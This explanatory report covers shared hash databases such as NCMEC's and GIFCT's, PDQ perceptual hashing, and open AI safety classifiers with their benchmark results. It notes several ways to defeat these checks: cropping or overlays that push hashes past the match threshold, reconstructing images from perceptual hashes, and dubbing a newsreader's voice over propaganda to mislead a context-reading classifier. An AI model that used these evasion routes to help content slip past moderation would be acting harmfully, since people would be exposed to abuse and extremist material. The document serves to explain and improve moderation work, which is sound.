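# Lessons from shared hash databases and industry consortia for open AI safety classifiers

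## What shared hash databases are and who runs them

A shared hash database is a pooled list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known prohibited material, such as images of child sexual abuse or terrorist propaganda. Several online services check their users' uploads against the same list. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. Hashes let a service recognise a listed picture without keeping a copy of it, and let one organisation alert others to a picture without sending it. Both properties matter because possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries.

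Child protection bodies built the earliest of these lists. *SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer's survey of content moderation for encrypted services, traces the practice at the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) to the early 2000s. It sped up in 2008, when NCMEC adopted PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that recognises near-copies of an image. Technology companies later pooled hashes of terrorist material. More recently, AI developers and nonprofits have begun releasing free safety classifiers, models that judge content nobody has seen before, and many services may come to depend on the same few classifiers. Shared hash lists are an older example of many services depending on a few common tools, with about two decades of practice to learn from.

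Matching against a list works because the same files are shared repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, of which only 13.9 million images and 7.3 million videos were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions. NCMEC's counts cover only material that companies detected and reported, not everything in circulation, and companies that match against lists will tend to report known files.

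### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, identifies one exact file. Two different files almost never share a hash by accident, and a secure cryptographic hash reveals nothing about a file to someone who does not already have it. But changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash, so a listed picture saved in another format or at another size no longer matches the list.

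A perceptual hash avoids this by using the image's appearance rather than its stored bytes. It stays nearly the same when someone compresses or resizes the image, so a service can find near-copies. Tom Thorley, then director of technology at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry consortium, compared the two kinds of hash in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023). He wrote that cryptographic hashes have very high precision (the share of matches that are right) but low recall (the share of copies that the system catches), while perceptual hashes give up some precision for higher recall and take more resources to compute, store and compare. The GIFCT database holds both kinds.

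PDQ, an image hash whose code anyone can download, shows how a program turns a photograph into a string of bits. Meta, then called Facebook, released it in August 2019 with a counterpart for video, TMK+PDQF, and announced both in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the page for a version in the Go programming language, describes the steps. The program shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels and discards the colour. It then smooths the result and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values. A discrete cosine transform rewrites that grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark down to fine texture. PDQ keeps the numbers for a 16 by 16 block of the broadest patterns, 256 in all. Each number above the median becomes a 1, and the rest become 0s.

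Compression mostly disturbs fine texture, which the program has already discarded, so the bits hardly change. Cropping changes them more, because it shifts everything in the picture relative to the frame and so alters the broad patterns too.

Perceptual hashes can sometimes be reversed, although operators often describe hashes as irreversible. GIFCT defines a hash as a numerical representation that nobody can reverse-engineer to recreate the original, which is a fair description only of cryptographic hashes. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reviews attacks that reconstruct recognisable images from PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes, and Thorley had already acknowledged signs in 2023 that AI systems could reverse some hashing algorithms. A leaked list of perceptual hashes could therefore allow people to reconstruct recognisable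 images. According to Scheffler and Mayer, operators also keep hashes secret to protect investigative methods and prevent evasion.

### From upload to match

When a user uploads an image, the service computes its hash and compares it with each hash on the list by counting the positions at which the two differ, a number called the Hamming distance. If the distance to any listed hash is at or below a threshold the service set in advance, the service treats the upload as a match and either sends it to a human reviewer or acts on it automatically.

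Suppose hashes are 16 bits long, the threshold is 2, and the list contains the hash 1011 0010 1110 0100. Three uploads arrive.

| Upload | Hash | Hamming distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed picture, compressed | 1011 0110 1010 0100 | 2 | Match |
| The listed picture, cropped | 1001 0110 1010 0101 | 4 | No match |
| An unrelated picture | 0110 1011 0101 0100 | 8 | No match |

The compressed copy differs from the listed hash only at the sixth and tenth positions. The unrelated picture differs at half of all positions, about what chance would produce. The cropped copy is a variant, an altered copy of a known item, and it is not matched. A threshold of 4 would match it, but every increase in the threshold also matches more unrelated pictures, so no threshold prevents both missed variants and false matches.

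PDQ hashes have 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. In documentation reproduced on pkg.go.dev, Meta recommends treating two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer bits, about an eighth of the total. Some accounts put the threshold at 30, which almost always gives the same matches. This is because PDQ sets each bit by comparing a value with the median, so a normal hash has as many ones as zeros, and two such hashes can only differ at an even number of positions. PDQ also gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100. Meta advises discarding hashes that score 49 or lower, since a tiny or nearly blank image has too few features for a reliable hash.

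*Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) shows how several edits changed one image's hash. Heavy compression changed 2 bits, shrinking the image changed 10, adding noise to 40% of the pixels changed 14, and cropping by 10 pixels changed 18, all below the threshold of 31. A different image differed by 120 bits, close to the 128 expected by chance. One image is only an illustration, but the pattern agrees with a larger trial that the Australian Federal Police and Monash University ran on 225,887 abuse images from real investigations.

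In that trial, reported in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), the researchers converted each image to a randomly chosen file format, and 99.96% of the copies stayed within the threshold distance of 30. Almost 95% of the hashes did not change. Other edits changed the hashes much more. When the researchers pasted an opaque police logo into the corner of each image, which they called an extreme case, just over half of the copies fell outside the threshold. Cropping less than 5% of an image was also enough to push it past 30. PDQ can produce extra hashes to allow for rotated and mirrored copies, but even with these, catching cropped images would have required a threshold near 60. That would have increased the risk of false matches, in which the system mistakes an unlisted item for a listed one.

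That risk also grows with the length of the list. A service compares each upload with every entry, so an error rate that looks negligible for one pair of images adds up over millions of pairs. Kazempourradi and colleagues, writing about registries that trace the origin of media, estimate that a service with millions of entries needs a false-match rate of at most one in ten million comparisons.

Video needs a different method. TMK+PDQF samples a video at 15 frames per second, computes a variant of PDQ for each frame and combines the results into a 258-kilobyte file. The program first compares one kilobyte of each file, which is enough to tell most videos apart, and compares the rest only if those match. Its scores measure similarity rather than distance, so a match requires a score of at least 0.7 in both rounds. Many services use a simpler method. *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a guide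 from the open-source safety software project ROOST, describes a set-up with PDQ for images and MD5 for video. MD5 is a cryptographic hash, so it would not match a re-encoded copy of a listed video.

The same guide covers what follows a match. A service that runs Coop, ROOST's review tool, connects it to HMA, Meta's open-source matching program, and enters the credentials that NCMEC issues. HMA then fetches new hashes every five minutes by default, and the service writes its own rules for sending matches to a queue. How much review a match needs depends on the material. According to *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), effectively no context would make a known child abuse image acceptable, so services can act on such matches quickly. Footage of an atrocity may be propaganda in one account and evidence in a human rights group's archive,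 and the two copies can have the same hash.

### The organisations that share hashes

NCMEC is a US nonprofit that receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with technology companies. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 service providers. More than 2,000 providers have registered to send reports to the CyberTipline, and just over 300 did so that year. US law requires companies to report abuse material once they become aware of it, but using the hash list is voluntary. More than 78 companies may use hash matching, since they can get hashes from other sources.

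NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a separate list for people who believe someone may share explicit images of them from before they turned 18. Requests come from the public rather than from analysts or companies, and the service passes the hashes to participating platforms. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds and assesses child abuse imagery online. It began hashing in 2015, and its list had reached 3,224,085 hashes by the end of 2025, including 175,011 for videos, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. A person grades every item, and a separate team checks the grading. The assessors reviewed 514,831 images and videos in 2025 and added 317,101 new ones to the list. The IWF exchanges hashes with the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database, so police investigators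 use its entries too. More than 200 companies belonged to the IWF in 2025, according to its *Our Dynamic Lists*, but only 54 subscribed to the hash lists. Members can choose other services, such as lists of web addresses and keywords.

GIFCT is the main consortium for terrorist and violent extremist material. Companies use it to share hashes and other tools. Four companies founded it in 2017, and it had 39 members at the end of 2025. Its database then contained about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. The items included about 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item has nearly six hashes on average, presumably because members hash the same item with several algorithms and also list its variants. The number of distinct items is therefore a better guide than the number of hashes to how much material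 the database covers.

Members sometimes withdraw hashes from the database, for instance when they no longer hold the original file and cannot check it again. In early 2023, Thorley counted about 280,000 distinct images and 90,000 distinct videos. Since then, the number of images has risen and the number of videos has fallen.

Joining GIFCT is also separate from using its database. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that have connected to the database or are connecting to it, counting Facebook, Instagram and Meta separately.

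Lantern is a programme of the Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that works against child sexual exploitation online. It covers accounts and behaviour as well as files. An adult who approaches a child in a game may move the conversation to a messaging app run by another company, which doesn't know what happened in the game. Companies in Lantern therefore share signals, which are indicators of harmful activity such as usernames, email addresses and hashes. A company that receives a signal investigates on its own service.

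StopNCII, operated by the British charity SWGfL, helps adults whose intimate images someone has shared, or threatens to share, without their consent. The person selects the image on their own phone or computer, the software computes the hash there, and StopNCII sends only the hash to participating companies. This protects the person's privacy, but unlike at NCMEC and the IWF, no analyst sees the image before its hash joins the list.

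NCMEC, the IWF and GIFCT each report their own figures. These figures count the entries on a list, not the uploads it stopped. Adding them together could count the same image more than once, because it can be on several lists under several hashes.

### How a hash travels from one company to another

Suppose a reviewer at one GIFCT member, company A, finds a propaganda video on its service. Company A computes the video's hash and checks the video against GIFCT's inclusion rule, the written criteria for what may go in the database. If the video meets the criteria, company A adds the hash to the database with labels for the type of content and, where relevant, the group behind it. It shares no information about the user who posted the video. GIFCT can also create hashes for the database.

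Later, someone uploads a copy to company B. Company B's system computes a hash of the upload, compares it with the database and finds the entry company A contributed. In GIFCT's sequence, company B then sends the upload to a human reviewer, who confirms the match, and the company acts under its own policies. It may remove the video, restrict it or leave it up. Members can also record in the database whether they agree with the item's labels and its inclusion.

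Neither a new entry nor a match automatically removes anything from another member's service. Company B decides what to do with the upload. ThreatExchange, Meta's platform for sharing signals among groups of companies, works the same way. A signal there comes with the contributor's opinion of what it indicates, other members can dispute that opinion, and Facebook's *Get Started with ThreatExchange* expressly rules out using the exchange to coordinate what companies remove.

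GIFCT does not dictate how its members use hashes, so this principle does not stop a company from setting its own system to delete every match without review. GIFCT's sequence includes a human reviewer as good practice, but the design of the database does not ensure that a person reviews each match.

### Open classifiers

An open safety classifier is a model that judges whether content breaks a rule, and whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run under a public licence. Unlike a hash list, it can flag new material, because it doesn't need an earlier copy to match against. Its answers are less certain, though. ROOST, which supports both kinds of tool, describes a match against a verified list such as NCMEC's as "a strong, reliable signal" and contrasts it with the output of AI classifiers. Much like NCMEC and GIFCT, the distributor of a classifier supplies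 many services with one tool that reflects someone's decision about what to prohibit. Someone has to make that decision, choose who may use the tool, and deal with people whose harmless photographs it flags on several services at once. The operators of hash databases faced these problems first, and in an easier form, because they can delete a bad entry from the list. To correct a classifier's bad judgement, its developer has to train a new version and hope that the services running the old one replace it.

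## How open safety classifiers reach a decision

A safety classifier estimates whether an upload breaks a rule, whereas a hash list match identifies the upload as a copy of a listed picture. A reviewer who doubts the classifier's estimate has no listed original to compare the upload with.

Most open classifiers are adapted language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. Its answers depend on its weights, also called parameters. To make a classifier, a developer trains the model further on content paired with correct verdicts, until the most likely next token is the verdict. Designs differ mainly in whether the rules are learned in training and stored in the weights, or written in a policy that the service sends with each post.

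### Classifiers trained on fixed categories

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) learns its rules during training. The developer of such a classifier chooses a list of harm categories, called a taxonomy, then collects and labels thousands of examples and trains the model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditionally trained classifier is never given the policy used to label its examples. It has to infer the rule from what the examples marked unsafe have in common. If most of the extremist posts in the training data show a flag, the model may learn to react to the flag rather than to the extremism.

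A service using Llama Guard 4 sends the model either a post or a user's message to a chatbot together with the chatbot's reply. The model accepts text and images. It labels the content safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the categories breached. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, note that Meta designed Llama Guard to check chatbot conversations, so it may suit ordinary social media posts less well.

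Changing the rules means collecting and labelling new examples and training the model again. Llama Guard 4 partly avoids this because it receives its category list as text in the prompt, and a service can substitute its own list. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* replaced Meta's categories with a policy for the social network Bluesky in a 2026 test. But new text doesn't undo the training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) scored image classifiers under five policies, and Llama Guard got 100 under one, about 42 under another and 0 under the other three. A model that kept applying its original rules, whatever policy it received, could produce scores like these.

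Developers still build classifiers with fixed policies. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes one that learns a 14-category policy during training and receives no policy text when it runs. This saves computation because the model doesn't have to process pages of rules with every post.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview, in two sizes. It is a policy-reading classifier, meaning the service that runs it supplies the rules as written text each time. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Few general taxonomies would include that category, but the forum can write a policy for it in an afternoon.

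The service puts its policy in a developer message, the part of the prompt reserved for instructions, and the post in a user message. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that read a policy, uses this arrangement. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives a verdict. The service decides what to do with that verdict, as it does with a hash match.

The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. OpenAI aimed to teach it how to get from a policy to a judgement, so that it could also apply policies it had never seen.

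The written reasoning can help a moderator work out why the model flagged a post and which sentence of the policy needs rewriting, but it isn't a dependable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the chain of thought can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

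Reasoning is also slow, because the model may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches a verdict. A service can set reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and a lower setting is faster but less careful. The larger version has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and its download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists it as fitting on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). TechInformed reported that the smaller version runs on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

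### CoPE and PolicyLM: quick answers from small models

CoPE, from the company Zentropi, also takes a policy and a post, but it skips the reasoning and outputs a single token, 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria and 0 if it doesn't. The first version, CoPE-A-9B, came out in July 2025. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that it responds in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, an older data-centre GPU.

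A small model that has to answer at once could easily classify posts by their general resemblance to hate speech instead of applying the policy. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory examples. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, then wrote stricter and more permissive versions. For some subjects they also made small changes to definitions, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies from one original. In the training data, the same post was labeled 1 under some policies and 0 under others, so the model could only get the labels right by using the policy text.

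This training only works if each policy gives a clear answer. To find vague wording, the researchers had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. An AI labelling tool then applied both wordings to the same posts, and the researchers examined the posts that received different labels. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the agreement score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9 out of 1. The method therefore suits rules that different people would apply in the same way much better than it suits a rule against "offensive" posts.

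Zentropi has since released larger models. CoPE-B-A4B, from May 2026, accepts up to 256,000 tokens of policy and content, 32 times as many as CoPE-A-9B. It still gives a single yes or no, so a service with separate rules on hate, threats and self-harm has to run it three times to learn which rule a post broke. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), published in October, describes a model that removes this limit by answering many policy questions in one pass, without generating any tokens. When questions are combined, one answer can influence another. Zentropi trained the model to keep its answers independent, but still suggests rerunning uncertain cases one question at a time before taking a sensitive action.

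PolicyLM-1.7B, which the company Musubi released in October 2026, is smaller still. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category in the service's policy. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as fast enough for live chat, whereas models that write out their answers take seconds per check.

A service turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold, and the right threshold can be far from 0.5. *PolicyLM-1B*, Baseten's page for an earlier and smaller version, lists a default threshold of 0.115 for a custom policy and a threshold of 0.435 for a setting meant to reduce wrong flags. A post that scores 0.2 would be flagged under the default but not under the higher threshold.

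A more serious limitation, according to the same page, is that PolicyLM-1B bases its verdict mostly on the content and does not read each clause of the policy closely. A service that edits one rule therefore can't rely on the verdict changing. Ponak and colleagues report no test of whether the 1.7B version does better. A service that adds an exception for news reports should test the model on news reports before relying on the exception.

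| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | CoPE-B-A4B | PolicyLM-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text or images, with preset categories | Text and a written policy | Text and a written policy | Text and a written policy |
| Output | Safe or unsafe, with categories | Reasoning, then a verdict | 1 or 0 | A score for each category |
| Parameters | 12 billion | 117 billion or 21 billion | 25.2 billion | 1.7 billion |
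| Licence | Meta's own Llama licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Open weights; launch post names no licence |
| Speed | One pass, no reasoning | Slower, because it reasons first | Under a second | Fast enough for live chat |
| When rules change | Label new examples and retrain | Edit the policy and test again | Edit the policy and test again | Edit the policy and test again |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification. CoPE-A-9B was released under an OpenRAIL licence, a type that can forbid particular uses, such as mass surveillance. Zentropi discourages the use of CoPE-B-A4B for surveillance, but the model's licence doesn't prohibit it. The speed listed for CoPE-B-A4B in the table comes from ROOST, which tested the model on widely available GPUs.

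Switching to a newer policy-reading model can require a service to make adjustments even when its rules stay the same. Zentropi's model documentation, *CoPE-B-A4B*, advises services moving from CoPE-A to reset their confidence thresholds, because the newer model tends to be more certain of its answers, and to revise their policies, because wording that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

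### One news clip under three checks

Imagine a broadcaster uploads a report about a terrorist group to an online service. For four seconds, a propaganda image whose hash is on a shared list fills the screen while the presenter condemns the group. The service bans terrorist propaganda but allows news reporting that doesn't promote it.

A hash of the whole video file matches nothing, because the report is a new file. If the service also takes still frames from the video and computes a perceptual hash for each, the frames that show the image will probably match. The service then knows which listed item appears and how the contributor labelled it. The match is correct but contains no information about the presenter's words or the purpose of the report. If the broadcaster had shown the image in a small box behind the presenter, the frame hashes would probably have missed it.

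Next, the service sends several frames and a transcript to Llama Guard 4, which may return "safe", or "unsafe" with a category for violence. The standard categories don't mention this service's exception, so the result depends on how Meta's training examples treated news footage. A moderator who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the model failed to detect the journalistic purpose or detected it and gave it no weight.

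gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text, so the service gives it the policy, the transcript and a written description of the frames. The policy contains the exception, and the model can conclude that the report is allowed and explain why. If another service has no exception for news, the same model should find a breach in the same clip. The verdict is only as good as the description, though. If the description leaves out the propaganda image, the model will judge an ordinary discussion of terrorism. And a model that gives weight to context can also be misled by it, for example when someone adds a newsreader's voice to real propaganda.

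The hash check and the policy-reading model can compensate for each other's limits here. The service could add the label from the hash match to the description. The label would identify the image as listed propaganda, so the model would only have to assess how the report uses it.

### What the accuracy tests found

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on three sets of content and compared it with Safety Reasoner, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking, and the gpt-oss models it was built from. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model labelled the post correctly under every policy. The other two tests used a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a public dataset of questions people asked a chatbot. Results on those two tests are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are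 right) and recall (the share of breaches the model catches).

| Model | Every policy right, internal test | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

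A model can score 46.3% on this test even if its accuracy on each policy is much higher. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, the test resembles what a service with many rules needs, and no model scored much above 50%.

The extra training helped most on OpenAI's own test, where it added about 14 points to the larger model's score and 11 to the smaller one's. It added between two and four points on the two public datasets. OpenAI's internal policies are probably closer to what it used in training, so the public results are a better guide to what another service can expect. The smaller model did as well as the larger one on the public datasets.

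OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this comparison, but the claim is more credible because it goes against OpenAI's interest in promoting the new model. A new forum lacks the years of moderation decisions that give a large platform that many examples, so a policy-reading model may be the best it can get.

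Chakrabarti and colleagues compared CoPE-A-9B with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, and with two fixed classifiers, Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B and Google's ShieldGemma-9B. They tested the models under their own policies, using posts and policy variants they had kept out of training, and also on Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. The table gives F1 scores. A dash means the paper leaves out a fixed classifier because the subject is outside its taxonomy.

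| Test | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard3-8B | ShieldGemma-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, internal set | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

The two hate speech results show how much a classifier's score depends on whose definition the test uses. CoPE led LlamaGuard3 by 17 points on Zentropi's policies but by only one point on Ethos. LlamaGuard3 could evidently recognise hate speech, but it did worse when it had to follow a definition other than its own. The sexual content result is consistent with this. Everything LlamaGuard3 flagged was a breach, but it caught only 43% of the breaches, as a model with a narrower definition would.

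Zentropi published newer results in May 2026, again on its own policies. Averaged over seven subjects, CoPE-B-A4B scored 0.81, CoPE-A-9B 0.80, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.78 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 0.75. The fixed classifiers scored far lower, with 0.58 for ShieldGemma-9B and 0.52 for LlamaGuard4-12B. The two CoPE models had similar averages but differed widely on some subjects. On sexual content, CoPE-B-A4B scored 0.81, against 0.95 for its predecessor. Zentropi says a service can address this drop by matching its policy more closely to its own labelled examples. The same CoPE-A-9B model scored ten points lower on hate speech than in the 2025 paper, after Zentropi relabelled its test set.

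These comparisons support the claim that policy-reading models follow unfamiliar rules better than fixed classifiers do. They are weaker evidence about which policy-reading model is best, because Zentropi wrote the policies, produced the labels with help from AI and sells a service built on the winning models. Zentropi also designed the benchmark behind its latest claim, that CoPE-B-S1 raised its score for following different policies from 0.634 to 0.766. ROOST reports that safety teams repeatedly complain about the lack of reliable benchmarks. Such benchmarks are harder to build for policy-reading models because the right answers change with each policy.

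The accuracy of open safety classifiers in languages other than English is mostly unknown. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in US English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, and the smaller version scored 81.9% in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning effort. The exam didn't involve applying a policy, but a model that handles a language poorly is unlikely to moderate content in that language well.

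### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when it tests well, because few posts on a real service break any given rule. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) break the rule, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
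| Break the rule | 1,000 | 950 |
| Do not break the rule | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged posts, or about 9%, break the rule. The classifier rarely makes mistakes, but 999 posts follow the rule for every one that breaks it, so even a low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. If 10% of posts broke the rule, the same classifier would flag 104,000 posts, and about 91% of those flags would be correct. The whole difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of posts that break the rule.

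Precision figures from a test therefore don't carry over to a live service. CoPE-A-9B had a precision of 89% and a recall of 93% on Zentropi's hate speech set. If half the posts in that set broke the rules, the model wrongly flagged about 11% of the rest. With the same error rates on a service where 0.1% of posts break the rules, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The real figure would probably be better, because test sets contain many borderline posts, while most posts on a live service clearly break no rule. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports a similar caution from OpenAI about its new classifier for child abuse images, that precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a test set.

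For half its flags to be correct, the service in the example would need a classifier that wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless post in a thousand while still catching 95% of breaches. Raising the threshold would reduce wrong flags but miss more breaches. The service could instead send the 10,940 flagged posts, about 1% of all posts, to a slower model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. If this second model had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would keep about 900 breaches and 100 harmless posts, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two models are likely to misclassify some of the same posts, such as sarcastic ones.

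## How shared lists and policies define prohibited content

Services that use a shared list work with two rules, and whether a flag is correct depends on which one is applied. The inclusion rule determines what goes on the list, and each service's own policy determines what happens to a match. A service that permits news footage may leave a listed video online, and it may also ban a lot of content that isn't on the list. GIFCT (2022) explains that its inclusion rule can be narrower than its members' policies because it has to suit as many members as possible.

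For known child abuse material, shared lists and policies prohibit nearly the same content, because both can follow the criminal law and context almost never excuses a listed image. The hard decisions come before an image is listed, for example when an analyst can't tell whether the person in it is an adult.

Terrorist material is harder to define. According to GIFCT's *FAQs*, there is no universally agreed definition of terrorism, so GIFCT set the thresholds in its inclusion rule where its members broadly agreed. Context also matters more, because the same footage can be propaganda, news or evidence. Members can't use the rule to separate these uses, because they apply it to a file before anyone knows who will upload the next copy. The rule can only cover properties of the file itself, such as who made it, what it shows and whether it is a video or a document.

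Lists work even less well for hate and harassment. Services match child abuse and extremist material against hashes, but *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes hateful content as too plentiful, scattered and changeable for hashing alone. Services mostly use classifiers and user reports for it instead. Classifiers are therefore often used on the subjects whose definitions people agree on least.

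### How GIFCT's rule changed

GIFCT's founding companies avoided defining terrorism themselves by relying on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. From 2017, according to GIFCT's own review of the rule (GIFCT, 2021), a member could add an image or video only if it had removed the item as terrorist content and a group on that list had produced it. Nearly all the hashes therefore related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and other groups the UN had listed.

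In March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He was a far-right extremist who was not on the UN list, so the rule didn't cover his video. GIFCT created a separate category for it and then a general procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. By 2021, the protocol required four conditions: a real-world terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event had occurred; someone had recorded or livestreamed it; the footage showed murder or attempted murder; and the footage was spreading on members' services, or so widely elsewhere that it soon would be.

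Mass violence can meet these conditions without a finding that the attacker was a terrorist, and later entries include footage from attacks on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and a high school in Perry, Iowa. This let the companies agree on how to treat footage without first agreeing on what counts as terrorism. But the procedure covers only attackers who film themselves and whose footage reaches services like those of GIFCT's members. This may be one reason six of the 13 attacks with their own label at the end of 2025 took place in the United States.

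The rule still didn't cover the Christchurch gunman's manifesto, because he wasn't on the UN list and the database accepted only images and videos, while manifestos usually circulate as PDFs. Later in 2019, the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, cited the manifesto as a direct inspiration. GIFCT's 2021 review used this case to argue for a wider rule, since attackers often credit the writings of earlier attackers.

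After the review, GIFCT decided to include attackers' manifestos, the branded publications of violent groups, and web addresses that lead to material already covered by the rule. To qualify, a branded publication must promote a hate-based ideology and call for violence to advance it. The wider rule seems to have added little text so far. GIFCT counted about 200 distinct texts in 2022 and about 200 at the end of 2025. However, members can also hash the pictures inside a document, and GIFCT may count those as images.

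GIFCT now describes its rule as a flexible framework based on behaviour rather than on any single government's list. An item can enter the database because it is linked to a UN-listed group, because it fits one of four types of behaviour, or because a perpetrator produced it during an attack for which GIFCT activated its incident procedure. In 2021, every behavioural label began with "UN List", so the labels only sorted material from listed groups, whereas an item can now qualify on behaviour alone.

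### What the database contains

At the end of 2025, about 92% of the hashes had a behavioural label. The table gives the share of those hashes under each label, with definitions from GIFCT's 2022 report.

| Label | What it covers | Share of labelled hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | Praising, condoning or celebrating attacks after the fact | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence | Murder, torture, rape or serious injury of defenceless people | 16.02% |
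| Recruitment and instruction | Seeking followers, guiding them or giving operational instructions | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threat | A public, specific and credible threat of imminent violence | 2.07% |

Most of the database therefore falls under the label that requires the most interpretation. A reviewer can see whether a video shows a killing, but has to judge whether a speaker condones one. Experts can also disagree about which label fits. GIFCT's example is the manifesto of the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. It both glorifies terrorism and gives instructions, so two reviewers might choose different labels even if both considered it terrorist material.

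The recruitment and instruction category has grown fastest, from under 1% of all hashes in 2022 to nearly 6% at the end of 2025. GIFCT doesn't explain the rise, which could come from new material or from members relabelling old entries.

These figures count hashes, so an item with many variants adds more to them than an item with one. The video of a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, about one in twenty of the database, while the Louisville attack accounts for three. A label could have a large share because many different items fit it, or because members hashed a few items many times.

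In 2022, GIFCT reported that 96.56% of the hashes with an ideology label in its database were labelled Islamist extremist, 1.60% white supremacy and 1.11% far right. These shares may not represent the whole database, because the labels were new and voluntary, and by GIFCT's count only 0.05% of all hashes had one. GIFCT attributed the imbalance to the database's original restriction to groups on the UN list, and expected it to change as members used the labels more and added other kinds of material.

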